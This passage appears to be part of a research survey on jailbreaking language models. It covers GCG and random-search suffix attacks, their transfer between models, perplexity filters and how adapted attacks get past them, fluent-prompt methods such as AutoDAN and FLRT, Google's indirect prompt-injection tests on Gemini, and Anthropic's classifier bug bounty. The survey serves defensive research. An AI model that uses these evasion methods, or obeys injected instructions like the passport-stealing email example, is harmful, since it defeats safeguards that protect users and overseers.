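A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions allow 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different strings. A standard GCG run measures 256,000 of them.

Such a small sample can be enough because the loss measures progress even among strings that fail. A suffix that raises the probability of the target from one in a million to one in a thousand still fails as an attack, but the search can improve it further. Each string has about a million neighbours that differ from it in one token, and twenty substitutions can turn any string into any other. The search therefore only needs to find a neighbour with a slightly lower loss in most steps.

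The attacker also doesn't need to find one particular string. If only one string in 10⁸⁰ worked, about 10¹⁴ would still work. Nobody has counted the working strings, but searches that start from different random seeds end with different strings. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) varied only the seed and obtained 100 distinct suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, though not every suffix worked.

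All of this depends on a graded signal. An attacker who sees only the judge's YES or NO can't tell which of two rejected responses came closer to a YES. The GRPO update described earlier has the same limitation, because if all eight responses in a group get a NO, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

### Random search

The simplest alternative replaces a token at random and keeps the change if the loss falls. It needs no gradient, but it does need the probability the model assigns to the target. Two large comparisons of random and gradient-guided search seem at first to contradict each other.

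*Claudini* (2026) gave 33 published methods equal computation to find 15 tokens that would make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Averaged over five models, the loss (lower is better) was 4.43 for GCG and 12.33 for random search. The best published method, a refinement of GCG, reached 3.23, and methods designed by an AI agent reached 1.85. A newer method that searches over continuous values, gradually pushing each position towards a single token, reached 4.47, so continuous search can now do about as well as GCG.

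In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on ten open chatbots and got nearly the opposite result. Random search succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests on average, and GCG on 28 per cent. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 95 and 9 per cent.

In this second comparison, random search placed the request and the suffix inside a readable, hand-written template, whereas GCG added its suffix to the bare request. The 89 per cent therefore reflects the template and the search together, and doesn't show that random substitutions are better than guided ones. *Claudini* had removed the template from random search, along with starting strings tailored to each model. On the harder task, where neither method had these aids, gradients made a large difference. Even so, withholding gradients gives little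 protection against an attacker who can write a good template and read the model's probabilities.

### Transfer and newer models

Few outsiders can compute gradients for a commercial model, so much of the alarm about GCG was about suffixes that also worked on models not used to find them. Zou and colleagues optimised three suffixes on open models, then tried them on commercial chatbots, separately and joined together, with 388 harmful requests. At least one version worked for 86.6 per cent of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0 per cent on PaLM-2, 46.9 per cent on GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent on Claude 2. The researchers suggest that the GPT models were vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Transfer to other models improved during the first half of the 500 search steps and then declined, apparently because the suffix fitted the search models too closely.

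Later work found transfer much less reliable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used the same method on 13 open models. On three of them, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffixes did not increase harmful replies on average. Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or the reverse. The team reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They dispute that GCG reliably finds widely transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes exist.

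Ball and colleagues studied why some suffixes transfer and others don't. A chatbot's average internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. This difference defines a "refusal direction", and pushing the activity along it makes the model refuse. Suffixes that worked on new requests tended to push the activity strongly in the opposite direction. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one mattered little. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 also worked better on the less robust Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

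Direct attacks on newer models succeed at widely varying rates. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three models and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The success rate was 62.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0 per cent on GPT-OSS-20B. An older scoring method, which counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, gave 93.3 per cent for the Qwen model and 68.7 per cent for the Llama model, so early success rates based on it are probably too high.

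Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but their evidence is thin because the three models come from three developers who trained them differently. They also tested only 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, far fewer than the standard search, so 4.0 per cent is weak evidence of the most an attacker could achieve. Boreiko and colleagues found no simple effect of size. GCG succeeded on 1 per cent of requests on Llama-3.2-1B, 24 per cent on the 3-billion-parameter version and 36 per cent on the older Llama-2-7B. Tan and colleagues had measured a success rate of 39.9 per cent on the same 1-billion-parameter model. The studies used different requests and judges, and Boreiko and colleagues also gave every model a system prompt with safety instructions, so a GCG success rate is hard to interpret without these details.

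### Why the results look like gibberish

GCG's objective contains only the probability of the target. As *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes, it has no term for fluency, so the objective does not favor suffixes that make sense.

Senseless strings are also far more numerous than sensible ones. If we generously suppose that 100 different tokens could sensibly come next at every point in a text, there would be 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ sensible strings of 20 tokens, or one in every 10⁵⁴ possible strings. Under a similar assumption, only about 2,000 of the million possible single-token substitutions in a sensible 20-token string would keep it sensible. A search that ignores sense will soon pick one of the others, and nothing later in the search steers it back towards sensible text. The 2 per cent success rate in the word-swapping experiment of Ebrahimi and colleagues suggests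 how much requiring words that fit can reduce a search's success rate.

*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) gives a harmless example. GCG replaced the opening of a story about an abandoned house with a jumble of words and word fragments. A small story-writing model predicted the story's real next words better after the jumble than after the real opening, with a loss of 12.99 instead of 17.22.

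Such strings are not random to the model, but researchers disagree about what they have in common. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) hypothesizes that they lie near the target text in embedding space, so the model processes them much as it would a meaningful prompt. Boreiko and colleagues looked at pairs of neighbouring tokens instead. Strings that random search found against Llama-2-7B relied heavily on pairs that never occurred in a reference collection of a trillion tokens. Strings found against Llama-3.1-8B used more common pairs, so how unusual the strings are depends on the model under attack. Attackers can also add a limit on improbable text or a reward for fluency to the search, but the attack then succeeds less often or needs more computation.

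### Strings that change when typed

A search changes token numbers directly, but a user types characters, which a program called a tokenizer divides into tokens. Suppose a vocabulary contains "book", "case" and "bookcase". The search may settle on the tokens "book" and "case". Together they spell "bookcase", which the tokenizer would turn into a single token. The model would then receive a sequence the search never tested, and the attack might fail.

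To prevent this, GCG converts each candidate to text and back, and discards it if the tokens have changed. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, GCG skips this check when every candidate in a step fails it, so the final suffix may still be one that nobody can type. The problem also affects measurements, so *Claudini* excluded sequences that change in this way from its random targets, along with control tokens.

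Some attacks work even when the tokens change completely. Zou and colleagues found that their suffixes transferred to models that split the same text into quite different tokens, so those suffixes can't have depended on one exact split.

Unlike a user, a policy writes tokens directly, so it can output "book" and "case" as separate tokens. But if the grader receives the response as text and tokenises it again, it will still get the single token "bookcase". The policy then can't use an exploit that depends on the split, any more than a user can, however likely the policy is to write the two tokens.

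## Perplexity as a limit on the attacker

Token search usually produces strings to which a language model assigns very low probability. Perplexity expresses this improbability as a single number. Defenders use it to filter out text that scores above a threshold, and some researchers use such a threshold to define which inputs an attacker may submit. This definition limits the attacker's text as the norm ball limited changes to images, but it doesn't need a starting text. The limit constrains a real attacker only if a defender enforces it, because an outsider can otherwise paste in any string.

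### From token probabilities to a filter

For a text x of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] ),

which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose that a model scores two answers to the question about the first twenty odd numbers, and gives their tokens the following invented probabilities.

| Text | Probability of each token in turn | Product | Perplexity |
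|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is 400 | 0.1, 0.02, 0.5, 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| 400 is sum The | 0.0001, 0.05, 0.0002, 0.001 | 10⁻¹² | 1,000 |

With four tokens, the perplexity is the fourth root of one over the product of their probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Both texts contain the same words, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from their order. A different model would give different probabilities, so a perplexity means little unless you know which model computed it.

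The simplest filter scores the perplexity of the whole text, so ordinary text dilutes the score of a strange passage. If a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 follows 20 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt scores 447. If it follows 180 tokens of such text, the prompt scores 37, which hardly stands out. A windowed filter scores short stretches of the text separately and refuses the text if any stretch is over the threshold, so it would flag the suffix in both prompts. But this also gives harmless text more chances to be refused, because a single odd stretch is enough.

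A defender usually sets the threshold by measuring the perplexity of a sample of benign prompts and picking a value that only a chosen share of them exceed. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) used 735 real user prompts and allowed either 1 or 5 per cent of them to fail. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) used 5,000 real requests and allowed 10 per cent to fail. The resulting threshold was 245 with Mistral-7B as the scoring model and 536 with Qwen2.5-7B, so a defender who changes the scoring model has to set the threshold again.

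Lowering the perplexity threshold makes the filter catch more attacks but also refuse more harmless prompts. Because attacks are rare, even a small error rate on harmless prompts can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will refuse about 10,000 harmless prompts, which make up about 99 per cent of its refusals.

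### The first tests, in 2023

Researchers tried perplexity filters within weeks of the publication of GCG. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a standard set of harmful requests without suffixes. They also tested a filter that scored ten-token windows, with its threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in the same set. Both filters therefore let through every harmful request in the set when it had no suffix, and flagged only what the attack had added.

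On five open models, the filters caught every prompt with a GCG suffix, except that the whole-text filter let through 1 per cent on one model. They also flagged ordinary instructions, on average 6.3 per cent for the whole-text filter and 8.9 per cent for the windowed one. The highest rate for any combination of model and filter was 16 per cent. Jain and colleagues put this at about one prompt in ten overall, which they considered untenable for a filter that discards whatever it flags. They saw more promise in sending flagged prompts to other defences, or in using the flags to help find malicious users.

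They then let the attacker take the filter into account, by changing the loss that GCG minimises to

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl.

Here L_target is small when the model is likely to comply, L_ppl is small when the string has low perplexity, and α sets the balance between them. At α = 0.1, nearly all the strings passed the whole-text filter but only about 20 per cent passed the windowed one. At higher values of α, the attack did worse than sending the harmful request with no suffix. Shortening the strings from twenty tokens to ten raised the average success rate from 32 to 52 per cent and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17 to 32 per cent. Jain and colleagues concluded that the optimisers available at the time could not make the model comply while also keeping perplexity low, and left open whether better ones would.

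The other early test, in Alon and Kamfonas's *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), covered ordinary prompts more thoroughly. It used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90 per cent of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English.

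GCG prompts are fairly long because each consists of a complete request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length, which greatly reduced false alarms. In their test data, it detected 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

### Google's tests on Gemini

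Two years later, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on a commercial model in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They studied a different kind of attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the latest email, and the email might contain text that makes Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scored only the retrieved email, which is the part of the prompt that the attacker controls.

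The beam search attack ends its instructions with a string of unrelated tokens, such as "Competitive thinks shipped UNT Youtube ascent Finale". The filter detected most of these injections with few false alarms on a set of harmless emails.

| Where the attacker optimised the injection | Where the team tested it | Injections caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
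| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma 2, an open model | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 0.56% |

A window of 20 tokens gave the best trade-off of the sizes the team tried. With it, the filter caught 81 per cent of injections with no false alarms and 90.5 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Two other attacks, Actor Critic and TAP, use a language model to write and revise instructions in ordinary English. The filter caught none of their injections at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

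The team later put the same kind of filter in front of Gemini 2.0, again allowing 1 per cent false alarms. They measured how often an attack, this time delivered through a calendar invitation, both passed the filter and obtained the passport number. The attacker optimised the unadapted injections against a model without the filter, and the adapted ones with the filter in place.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, unadapted attack | Filter, adapted attack |
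|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

Beam search still succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time, although a similar filter had caught about three quarters of its injections. The two results come from different models and tasks, and they also measure different things. The detection rate covers all the injections that an attack produced, whereas the success rate is that of the single best one. An attacker needs only one injection that works, so a filter can stop most of a batch and still miss one that nearly always succeeds.

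Beam search and TAP succeeded less often when they were adapted to the filter. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter gave the search a noisy signal to follow, the same problem that misled early evaluations of image defences. The two lower success rates are not evidence that the filter works, because attackers don't have to adapt. An attacker who can run both versions will use the better one, which for TAP was the unadapted attack, with a success rate of 99.8 per cent.

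More recent tests confirm that perplexity filters rarely catch attacks written in ordinary prose. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran publicly circulating jailbreaks against six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 trials, 346 of which ended in a successful jailbreak. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on honest web documents and on ones rewritten to gain prominence in AI search results. It flagged 15 of 616 manipulated documents (2.4 per cent) and 252 of 5,544 honest ones (4.5 per cent), so a flag was weak evidence that a document was honest.

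Text that reads naturally to a person can still have high perplexity. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, a filter set to flag 1 per cent of real prompts caught all the random-looking attack prompts and about two thirds of the natural-looking ones. The natural-looking prompts were short requests with invented product names and sentences that broke off midway.

### A filter as a definition of allowed inputs

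Boreiko and colleagues wanted one rule for all attacks on language models so that the results would be comparable. Their rule allows any text that passes a particular perplexity filter. They also count the attacker's total computation.

The filter uses an N-gram model, which predicts each token from the few tokens before it by counting how often such sequences occur in a large collection of text. Boreiko and colleagues used pairs of tokens. Leaving aside a small correction for pairs that never occur, the probability of token b after token a is

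p(b | a) = (number of times a is followed by b) / (number of times a occurs).

The counts come from a collection of a trillion tokens. The filter computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens and rejects a text if any window scores above 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9 per cent of real text through. This threshold is far higher than the few hundred used in the neural filters above because a model that sees only one previous token predicts much less accurately than one that reads the whole context, so it gives even ordinary text a higher perplexity.

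Boreiko and colleagues preferred counting token pairs to using a neural model, although a neural model would better judge whether a text makes sense. One reason is that neural perplexity is not comparable across language models. If each chatbot scores the attacks on itself, the rule changes from target to target, as the thresholds of 245 and 536 illustrate, whereas counts give every attacker the same rule. Anyone can also look up which pair of tokens caused a rejection and how often that pair occurs in real text, which a neural network's output does not allow. Looking up a count also takes much less computation than running a neural network, which matters because a search that has to respect the rule must check it for every candidate.

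The filter cut the success rates of token searches to about zero when the attacks did not account for it. Testing only these attacks would have made the filter look like an almost complete defence. Boreiko and colleagues then changed the attacks to search only among texts that pass the filter.

| Attack | Average success without the filter | Average success after adapting to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 82% |
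| GCG | 28% | 24% |

GCG and random search both recovered nearly all their strength and still outperformed recent attacks in which a language model writes the prompt, even though those attacks produce fluent text that a perplexity filter should favour. Random search owes part of its 82 per cent to a hand-written template that passes the filter easily, but GCG kept about six sevenths of its success rate without a template. The ranking may not hold for other kinds of attack, since in Google's tests TAP, which uses a language model to write its injections, was the strongest method against an unfiltered Gemini in most settings.

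A little arithmetic helps to explain why adapting cost so little. Suppose that four of the eight tokens in a window have a probability of one in a hundred, and the other four have a probability of one in ten million. The perplexity of the window is then

(100⁴ × 10,000,000⁴)^(1/8) = 10^4.5 ≈ 31,600,

which is within the limit. A fifth token at one in ten million would raise it to about 133,000 and the filter would reject the text. Under these assumptions, half of the tokens in every window can be bizarre if the other half are moderately common. That removes most random strings but leaves a vast number for a search to work with, including strings with pairs that hardly ever occur in real text.

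This result appears to conflict with that of Jain and colleagues, whose adapted GCG attacks mostly failed. The two teams set very different thresholds. The 2023 filters rejected between 6 and 9 per cent of honest prompts on average, whereas the N-gram filter rejects about 0.1 per cent of real text and so lets through much stranger passages. The attack methods also differed, since Jain and colleagues included perplexity in the loss and Boreiko and colleagues searched only texts that the filter would allow. The N-gram filter's use of counts is a less likely explanation, because the adapted attacks by Boreiko and colleagues succeeded on 62 per cent of requests against that filter and at the same rate against a neural perplexity filter.

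The neural filter did make the attack take about 4.5 times as much computation. Jain and colleagues would count this in its favour. They argue that a computation budget is a reasonable limit to assume for an attacker on language models, because GCG already takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier. They also point out that an outsider often can't see which filters a company uses, so a filter could stop people who run published code unchanged and slow down the others. But a factor of 4.5 is unlikely to deter anyone with a serious motive and access to rented hardware.

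Stopping an unadapted attack is therefore weak evidence of how much a limit constrains the attacker. The fall to almost zero shows that token searches produce strings outside the permitted set when they don't account for the limit. The recovery to 82 and 24 per cent shows that the permitted set also contains many working strings, and only this second finding bears on which inputs the attacker can reach. Carlini and others had drawn the same lesson from the broken image defences, and it applies to any rule that an attacker can check in advance.

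### Honest text that scores high

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and plenty of legitimate text is unpredictable. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics may all trigger a perplexity filter, and that no single threshold or window size may suit every topic. A web address often ends in an arbitrary string of characters, and a programmer may name a variable almost anything. A service for programmers would presumably have to set its threshold high enough to let code through, and an attacker could then use less predictable text as well.

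A filter with a low average false-alarm rate can still be unusable for an entire country, because its false alarms can fall mostly on speakers of particular languages. The N-gram filter of Boreiko and colleagues accepts 99.9 per cent of real text from the kind of collection used to calibrate it, but it rejected 68.7 per cent of Finnish texts and none of the Chinese ones. Distance from English can't be the whole explanation, since Finnish at least uses the same alphabet. The way the tokenizer divides each language into pieces may matter more.

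Typing errors can be worse than foreign words. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's scores for three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

One extra letter raises the score almost eightfold, although every reader would understand the sentence. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but affects the score much less. Alon and Kamfonas, who also used GPT-2, found that the best simple threshold for separating attacks from ordinary prompts was 997, so their filter would refuse a four-word film review because of one typo. Perplexity also couldn't be computed for some very short replies in their data, such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks", because the calculation requires at least one earlier token to predict from. These replies make sense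 in a conversation, but the filter was applied to them without the earlier messages.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a test around this overlap. They collected 1,012 attack prompts from five methods, several of which aim for readable text, and chose 1,012 honest prompts with a similar spread of perplexities, half of them from a multilingual set of questions. On Llama-2-7B, whole-text perplexity separated the two groups no better than chance. That was nearly inevitable because they had matched the groups on perplexity, and real traffic may be easier to separate. The windowed filters are a fairer test because the groups were not matched on the perplexity of individual stretches of text. These filters were scored by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are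 correct. The best one reached 0.74, while flagging every prompt would have scored 0.67.

Their own detector reached 0.82 on the same prompts. It tracks the model's uncertainty about each next token, regardless of which token appears, and flags the prompt if that uncertainty stays above its usual level for long enough. An optimised suffix tends to keep this uncertainty high for many tokens in a row, even when the individual tokens are not especially improbable.

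### Nonsense that scores low

Repetition produces the opposite error. GCG starts from a placeholder of twenty exclamation marks, and in Alon and Kamfonas's data, prompts that still ended in this placeholder had a perplexity below 18, because each exclamation mark after the first few is easy to predict. These prompts did not work as attacks, but repetition can also hide working attacks from a perplexity filter.

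*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studied text that an attacker plants in a document collection so that an AI system will retrieve it. The planted text had a higher perplexity than clean documents, but repeating it several times brought its perplexity below theirs, and the attack still worked. Suppose the first copy has a perplexity of 1,000 and the model, having seen it once, gives each token of every later copy a probability of 0.9. Five copies together then have a perplexity of 4.3, less than half that of "The sum is 400" in the first example.

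Repetition works this well only against a filter that averages over the whole text and uses a model whose context includes earlier copies. The first copy would still stand out in a windowed filter. The N-gram filter gives every copy nearly the same score because its counts are fixed and its context is only one token, so its short context is an advantage here.

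## Adversarial prompts that read as ordinary text

An attacker who has to get past a perplexity filter or a person reading the logs needs text that looks natural. Papers on such attacks call the text fluent, readable, coherent or human-like, often interchangeably, but these words cover at least three different properties. A text has low perplexity if a particular language model gives it high probability. It is readable if a person can make sense of it. It is typical if people really send such text to the system in question. A text can have any one of these properties without the other two.

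| Text | Low perplexity | Readable | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and the of", repeated fifty times | yes | no | no |
| "Eleven senators alphabetised the trombones" | no | yes | no |
| A parcel tracking number pasted into a chat | no | no | yes |

Measuring perplexity requires a language model, while testing readability requires human readers and testing typicality requires a sample of real traffic. Most attack papers measure only perplexity, because a program can compute it thousands of times during a search.

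### Building fluency into the attack

The most direct method adds a fluency term to the loss of a token search, as Jain and colleagues did when they adapted GCG to their filter. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, explain why this works poorly. GCG shortlists tokens using only the gradient of the attack loss, so the shortlist may contain no token that reads well by the time the fluency term is applied. The search also edits a text of fixed length in any order, and unlike a changed pixel in a picture, a new word near the beginning can spoil the sense of everything after it.

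AutoDAN instead writes the text from left to right, as a language model does. It scores each possible next token t by

w · ln p(target | text so far, t) + ln p(t | text so far),

where the target is the reply the attacker wants and w sets the balance between the two aims. The shortlist uses an estimate of the same sum, so readable candidates survive to the final choice.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the attack term changes the choice of token mainly where several tokens are plausible. Suppose the term multiplies the probability of one particular token by 20. After "she went to the", many words could follow. The most likely might have a probability of 0.10 and the attacker's preferred token 0.02, which the factor raises to 0.40, enough to win. After "in accordance", the word "with" might have a probability of 0.98 and the preferred token 0.001, which the factor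 raises only to 0.02, so "with" is still chosen.

Zhu and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 harmful requests and tested them on 25 others. Their filter used Vicuna-13B to measure each suffix's perplexity and rejected any suffix that scored above 884, a threshold that 10 per cent of about 20,000 real user prompts exceeded. The results for Vicuna-7B, averaged over five runs, follow.

| Attack | Suffix perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
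|---|---|---|---|
| Request with no suffix | n/a | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a fluency term | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Plain token search was the strongest attack until the filter was applied. The 21 per cent success rate for the search with a fluency term depends heavily on the filter's threshold of 884, because the average perplexity of its prompts was only slightly higher. On Guanaco-7B, another open model, the same search averaged a perplexity of 287 and kept a success rate of 69.6 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for AutoDAN. The team counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which they found overstated the rate on Vicuna by about 10 per cent.

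The ordinary user prompts had a median perplexity of 126, ten times that of the AutoDAN suffixes. A filter would have had to reject more than 90 per cent of ordinary prompts to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60 per cent, so most of the working suffixes were more predictable than 90 per cent of ordinary prompts. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because each suffix follows a request that helps the model to predict it. But people also write less predictably than a language model does, and very low perplexity can be a sign that no person wrote a text. A defender could flag text with very low perplexity too, though an attacker who knew of the rule could choose less likely tokens.

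The suffixes used strategies similar to those of human jailbreaks. Some moved the request into a fictional world or another language, and others buried it under detailed formatting instructions. The objective does not explicitly reward these strategies, but text that is both probable and effective apparently tends to use them, at least on Vicuna. The readable suffixes also transferred better than GCG's when both methods used only Vicuna-7B. They made GPT-3.5 comply in 66.1 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 29.4 per cent, compared with 16.7 and 0 per cent for GCG.

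A third route is to train or prompt a model to write the attacks. This needs no separate term for fluency, because a language model mostly produces text that is probable under its own distribution. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) trains a model on readable suffixes written by another model, then repeatedly fine-tunes it to prefer the suffixes that drew the most harmful replies from the target. The method needs only the target's text output. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an attacking model gets five tries at each target, receives the reply and a score after every try, and learns from the scores through GRPO, the algorithm described in the first section. *AutoRISE* (2026) has a coding agent rewrite the program that produces the attacks.

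Success rates for trained attackers depend heavily on which evaluator judges the replies. On Llama-3-8B, with ten attempts per request, GASP succeeded on 71 per cent of requests according to its own evaluator and 34 per cent according to StrongREJECT, an independent one. Basani and Zhang think StrongREJECT misses subtle successes. But GASP's evaluator also guided its training, so the gap could also arise because the generator learned to exploit that evaluator's mistakes.

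According to *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), earlier attackers that adapted to their target found successful attacks with only a limited range of meanings. A failed run by such an attacker is therefore weak evidence about prompts unlike the ones it tried.

### Fluent to a model, nonsense to a reader

Fluent prompts that worked were harder to find on models with stronger safety training. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) lists published results for Llama-2-7B, on which AutoDAN succeeded for 31 per cent of requests with a perplexity of 769, and GCG for 56 per cent with a perplexity above 100,000. The paper's own method reached 96 per cent with a perplexity of 33. Thompson and Sklar also found that a search can satisfy a measure of fluency without producing fluent text.

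Their search penalised the perplexity of the whole prompt under the target model, and drew its substitutions from tokens that were likely under a language model. This lowered perplexity, but some prompts repeated a token dozens of times, and others were senseless in less obvious ways. One of them was nonsense to a human reader, yet its perplexity under Llama-2-7B was 17.6, well below the median of 126 that Zhu and colleagues measured for ordinary prompts with a related model.

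Perplexity is computed by a learned model and, like any learned score, is badly wrong on some inputs. These inputs are rare in ordinary text, so perplexity works well enough there. But a search that lowers perplexity for thousands of steps is a search for exactly these inputs. The resulting prompt is an adversarial input, in the first section's sense, to both the chatbot's refusal training and perplexity as a measure of naturalness.

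Thompson and Sklar changed the fluency term in two ways. They averaged the perplexity penalty over several models, reasoning that a text is much less likely to mislead two or three models at once. They also added a repetition penalty, in which a token that occurs n times contributes (n − 1)^1.5, which is 1 for two occurrences, 8 for five and 27 for ten. This penalty is crude because it also applies to ordinary repetition of words like "the".

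The evidence that this works is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The result of 96 per cent at a perplexity of 33 came from a run that used neither remedy, and Thompson and Sklar say that its prompts contain frequent repetitions. They used both remedies in a harder experiment, which sought a single prompt that would work for any request on three models. That prompt succeeded on 88 to 90 per cent of new requests, and its perplexity was between 106 and 124 on the three models. On Llama-3-8B, which was not used in the search, its perplexity was 242. Some of that difference may come from Llama 3's larger vocabulary, since longer tokens are harder to predict. A difference would also be expected if the search had partly overfitted the prompt to the three models it averaged over.

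The prompt is a long run-on passage that drifts from an approaching storm to distant galaxies before it reaches the task. Its phrases are mostly English, and a reader can follow it for a line or two, but it is hard to imagine a user typing it. Thompson and Sklar say they are unsure what to make of it. They consider human judgement the proper standard for fluency but found it too expensive to use inside the search, and they report perplexity instead of readers' ratings.

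Another weakness of averaging is that language models learn from much the same text and may share their mistakes. Suffixes that transfer between chatbots show that errors can carry over from one model to another. Averaging also does little to keep a whole text coherent. When Thompson and Sklar started longer searches from random tokens, patches of English, French and Japanese formed and grew within the same text, each fluent by itself. Starting from an empty prompt or a human-written one avoided this.

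Nasr and colleagues encountered the repetition problem with a different score. They rewarded their attacker for making a model more likely to output a chosen phrase. The attacker soon learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score but provided no evidence about the defence being tested, so the team checked their reported attacks by hand.

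### What human readers thought

Basani and Zhang showed 52 participants, mostly university students, 20 attack prompts, five from each of four methods, without saying which method produced each one. They report that 79.23 per cent found GASP's prompts the easiest to read, followed by 16.15 per cent for AdvPrompter, an earlier trained generator. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 52, but they match 206 and 42 out of 260, so the figures probably count five judgements per participant. The participants found prompts from GCG and AutoDAN harder to interpret and more often marked them as adversarial. Two groups used the name AutoDAN in 2023, and the method tested here seems to be different from the one by Zhu and colleagues.

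The survey supports the claim that trained generators write more readable attacks than token search does. It can't show that the attacks would pass as ordinary prompts, because it included no ordinary prompts for comparison. The sample was also small, at five prompts per method, and the students rated isolated texts, unlike a moderator who sees a whole conversation.

Basani and Zhang also had a language model rate 100 prompts from each method for readability. GASP scored 0.94 out of 1, about the same as two methods that prompt a model to write attacks, while GCG and AutoDAN scored much lower. The model ranked the methods in the same order as the students did, but nobody had optimised these prompts against the rater. The 17.6 prompt is a reason to doubt that the model and the students would still agree on prompts that had been optimised that way.

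### Bounties, competitions and laboratory tests

Outsiders attack commercial systems through a text box, and the best public evidence of which of these attacks work comes from paid competitions and the laboratories' own tests.

Anthropic ran a bug bounty on a prototype of its safety classifiers, which screened both the prompts and the replies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) estimates that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They looked for a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten. However, the prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use.

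Two strategies stood out among the most successful reports. One reworded a harmful question so that it looked innocent, and the other drew out very long answers, which earned points from the automatic grader for their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. The participants, who were working for money, found the weak spot of a learned grader much as an optimiser would. Even a version of Claude with no safety training gave a good enough answer to only about 16 per cent of a sample of their prompts, probably because the rewording had changed the question.

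Participants described using role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, encodings, and splitting a task into harmless parts. Some used other language models for help. Sharma and colleagues do not list optimised token strings among the methods. Their absence is weak evidence that no such strings exist, because participants could not see probabilities or gradients for Claude or the classifiers. The designers had also built the output classifier with GCG in mind.

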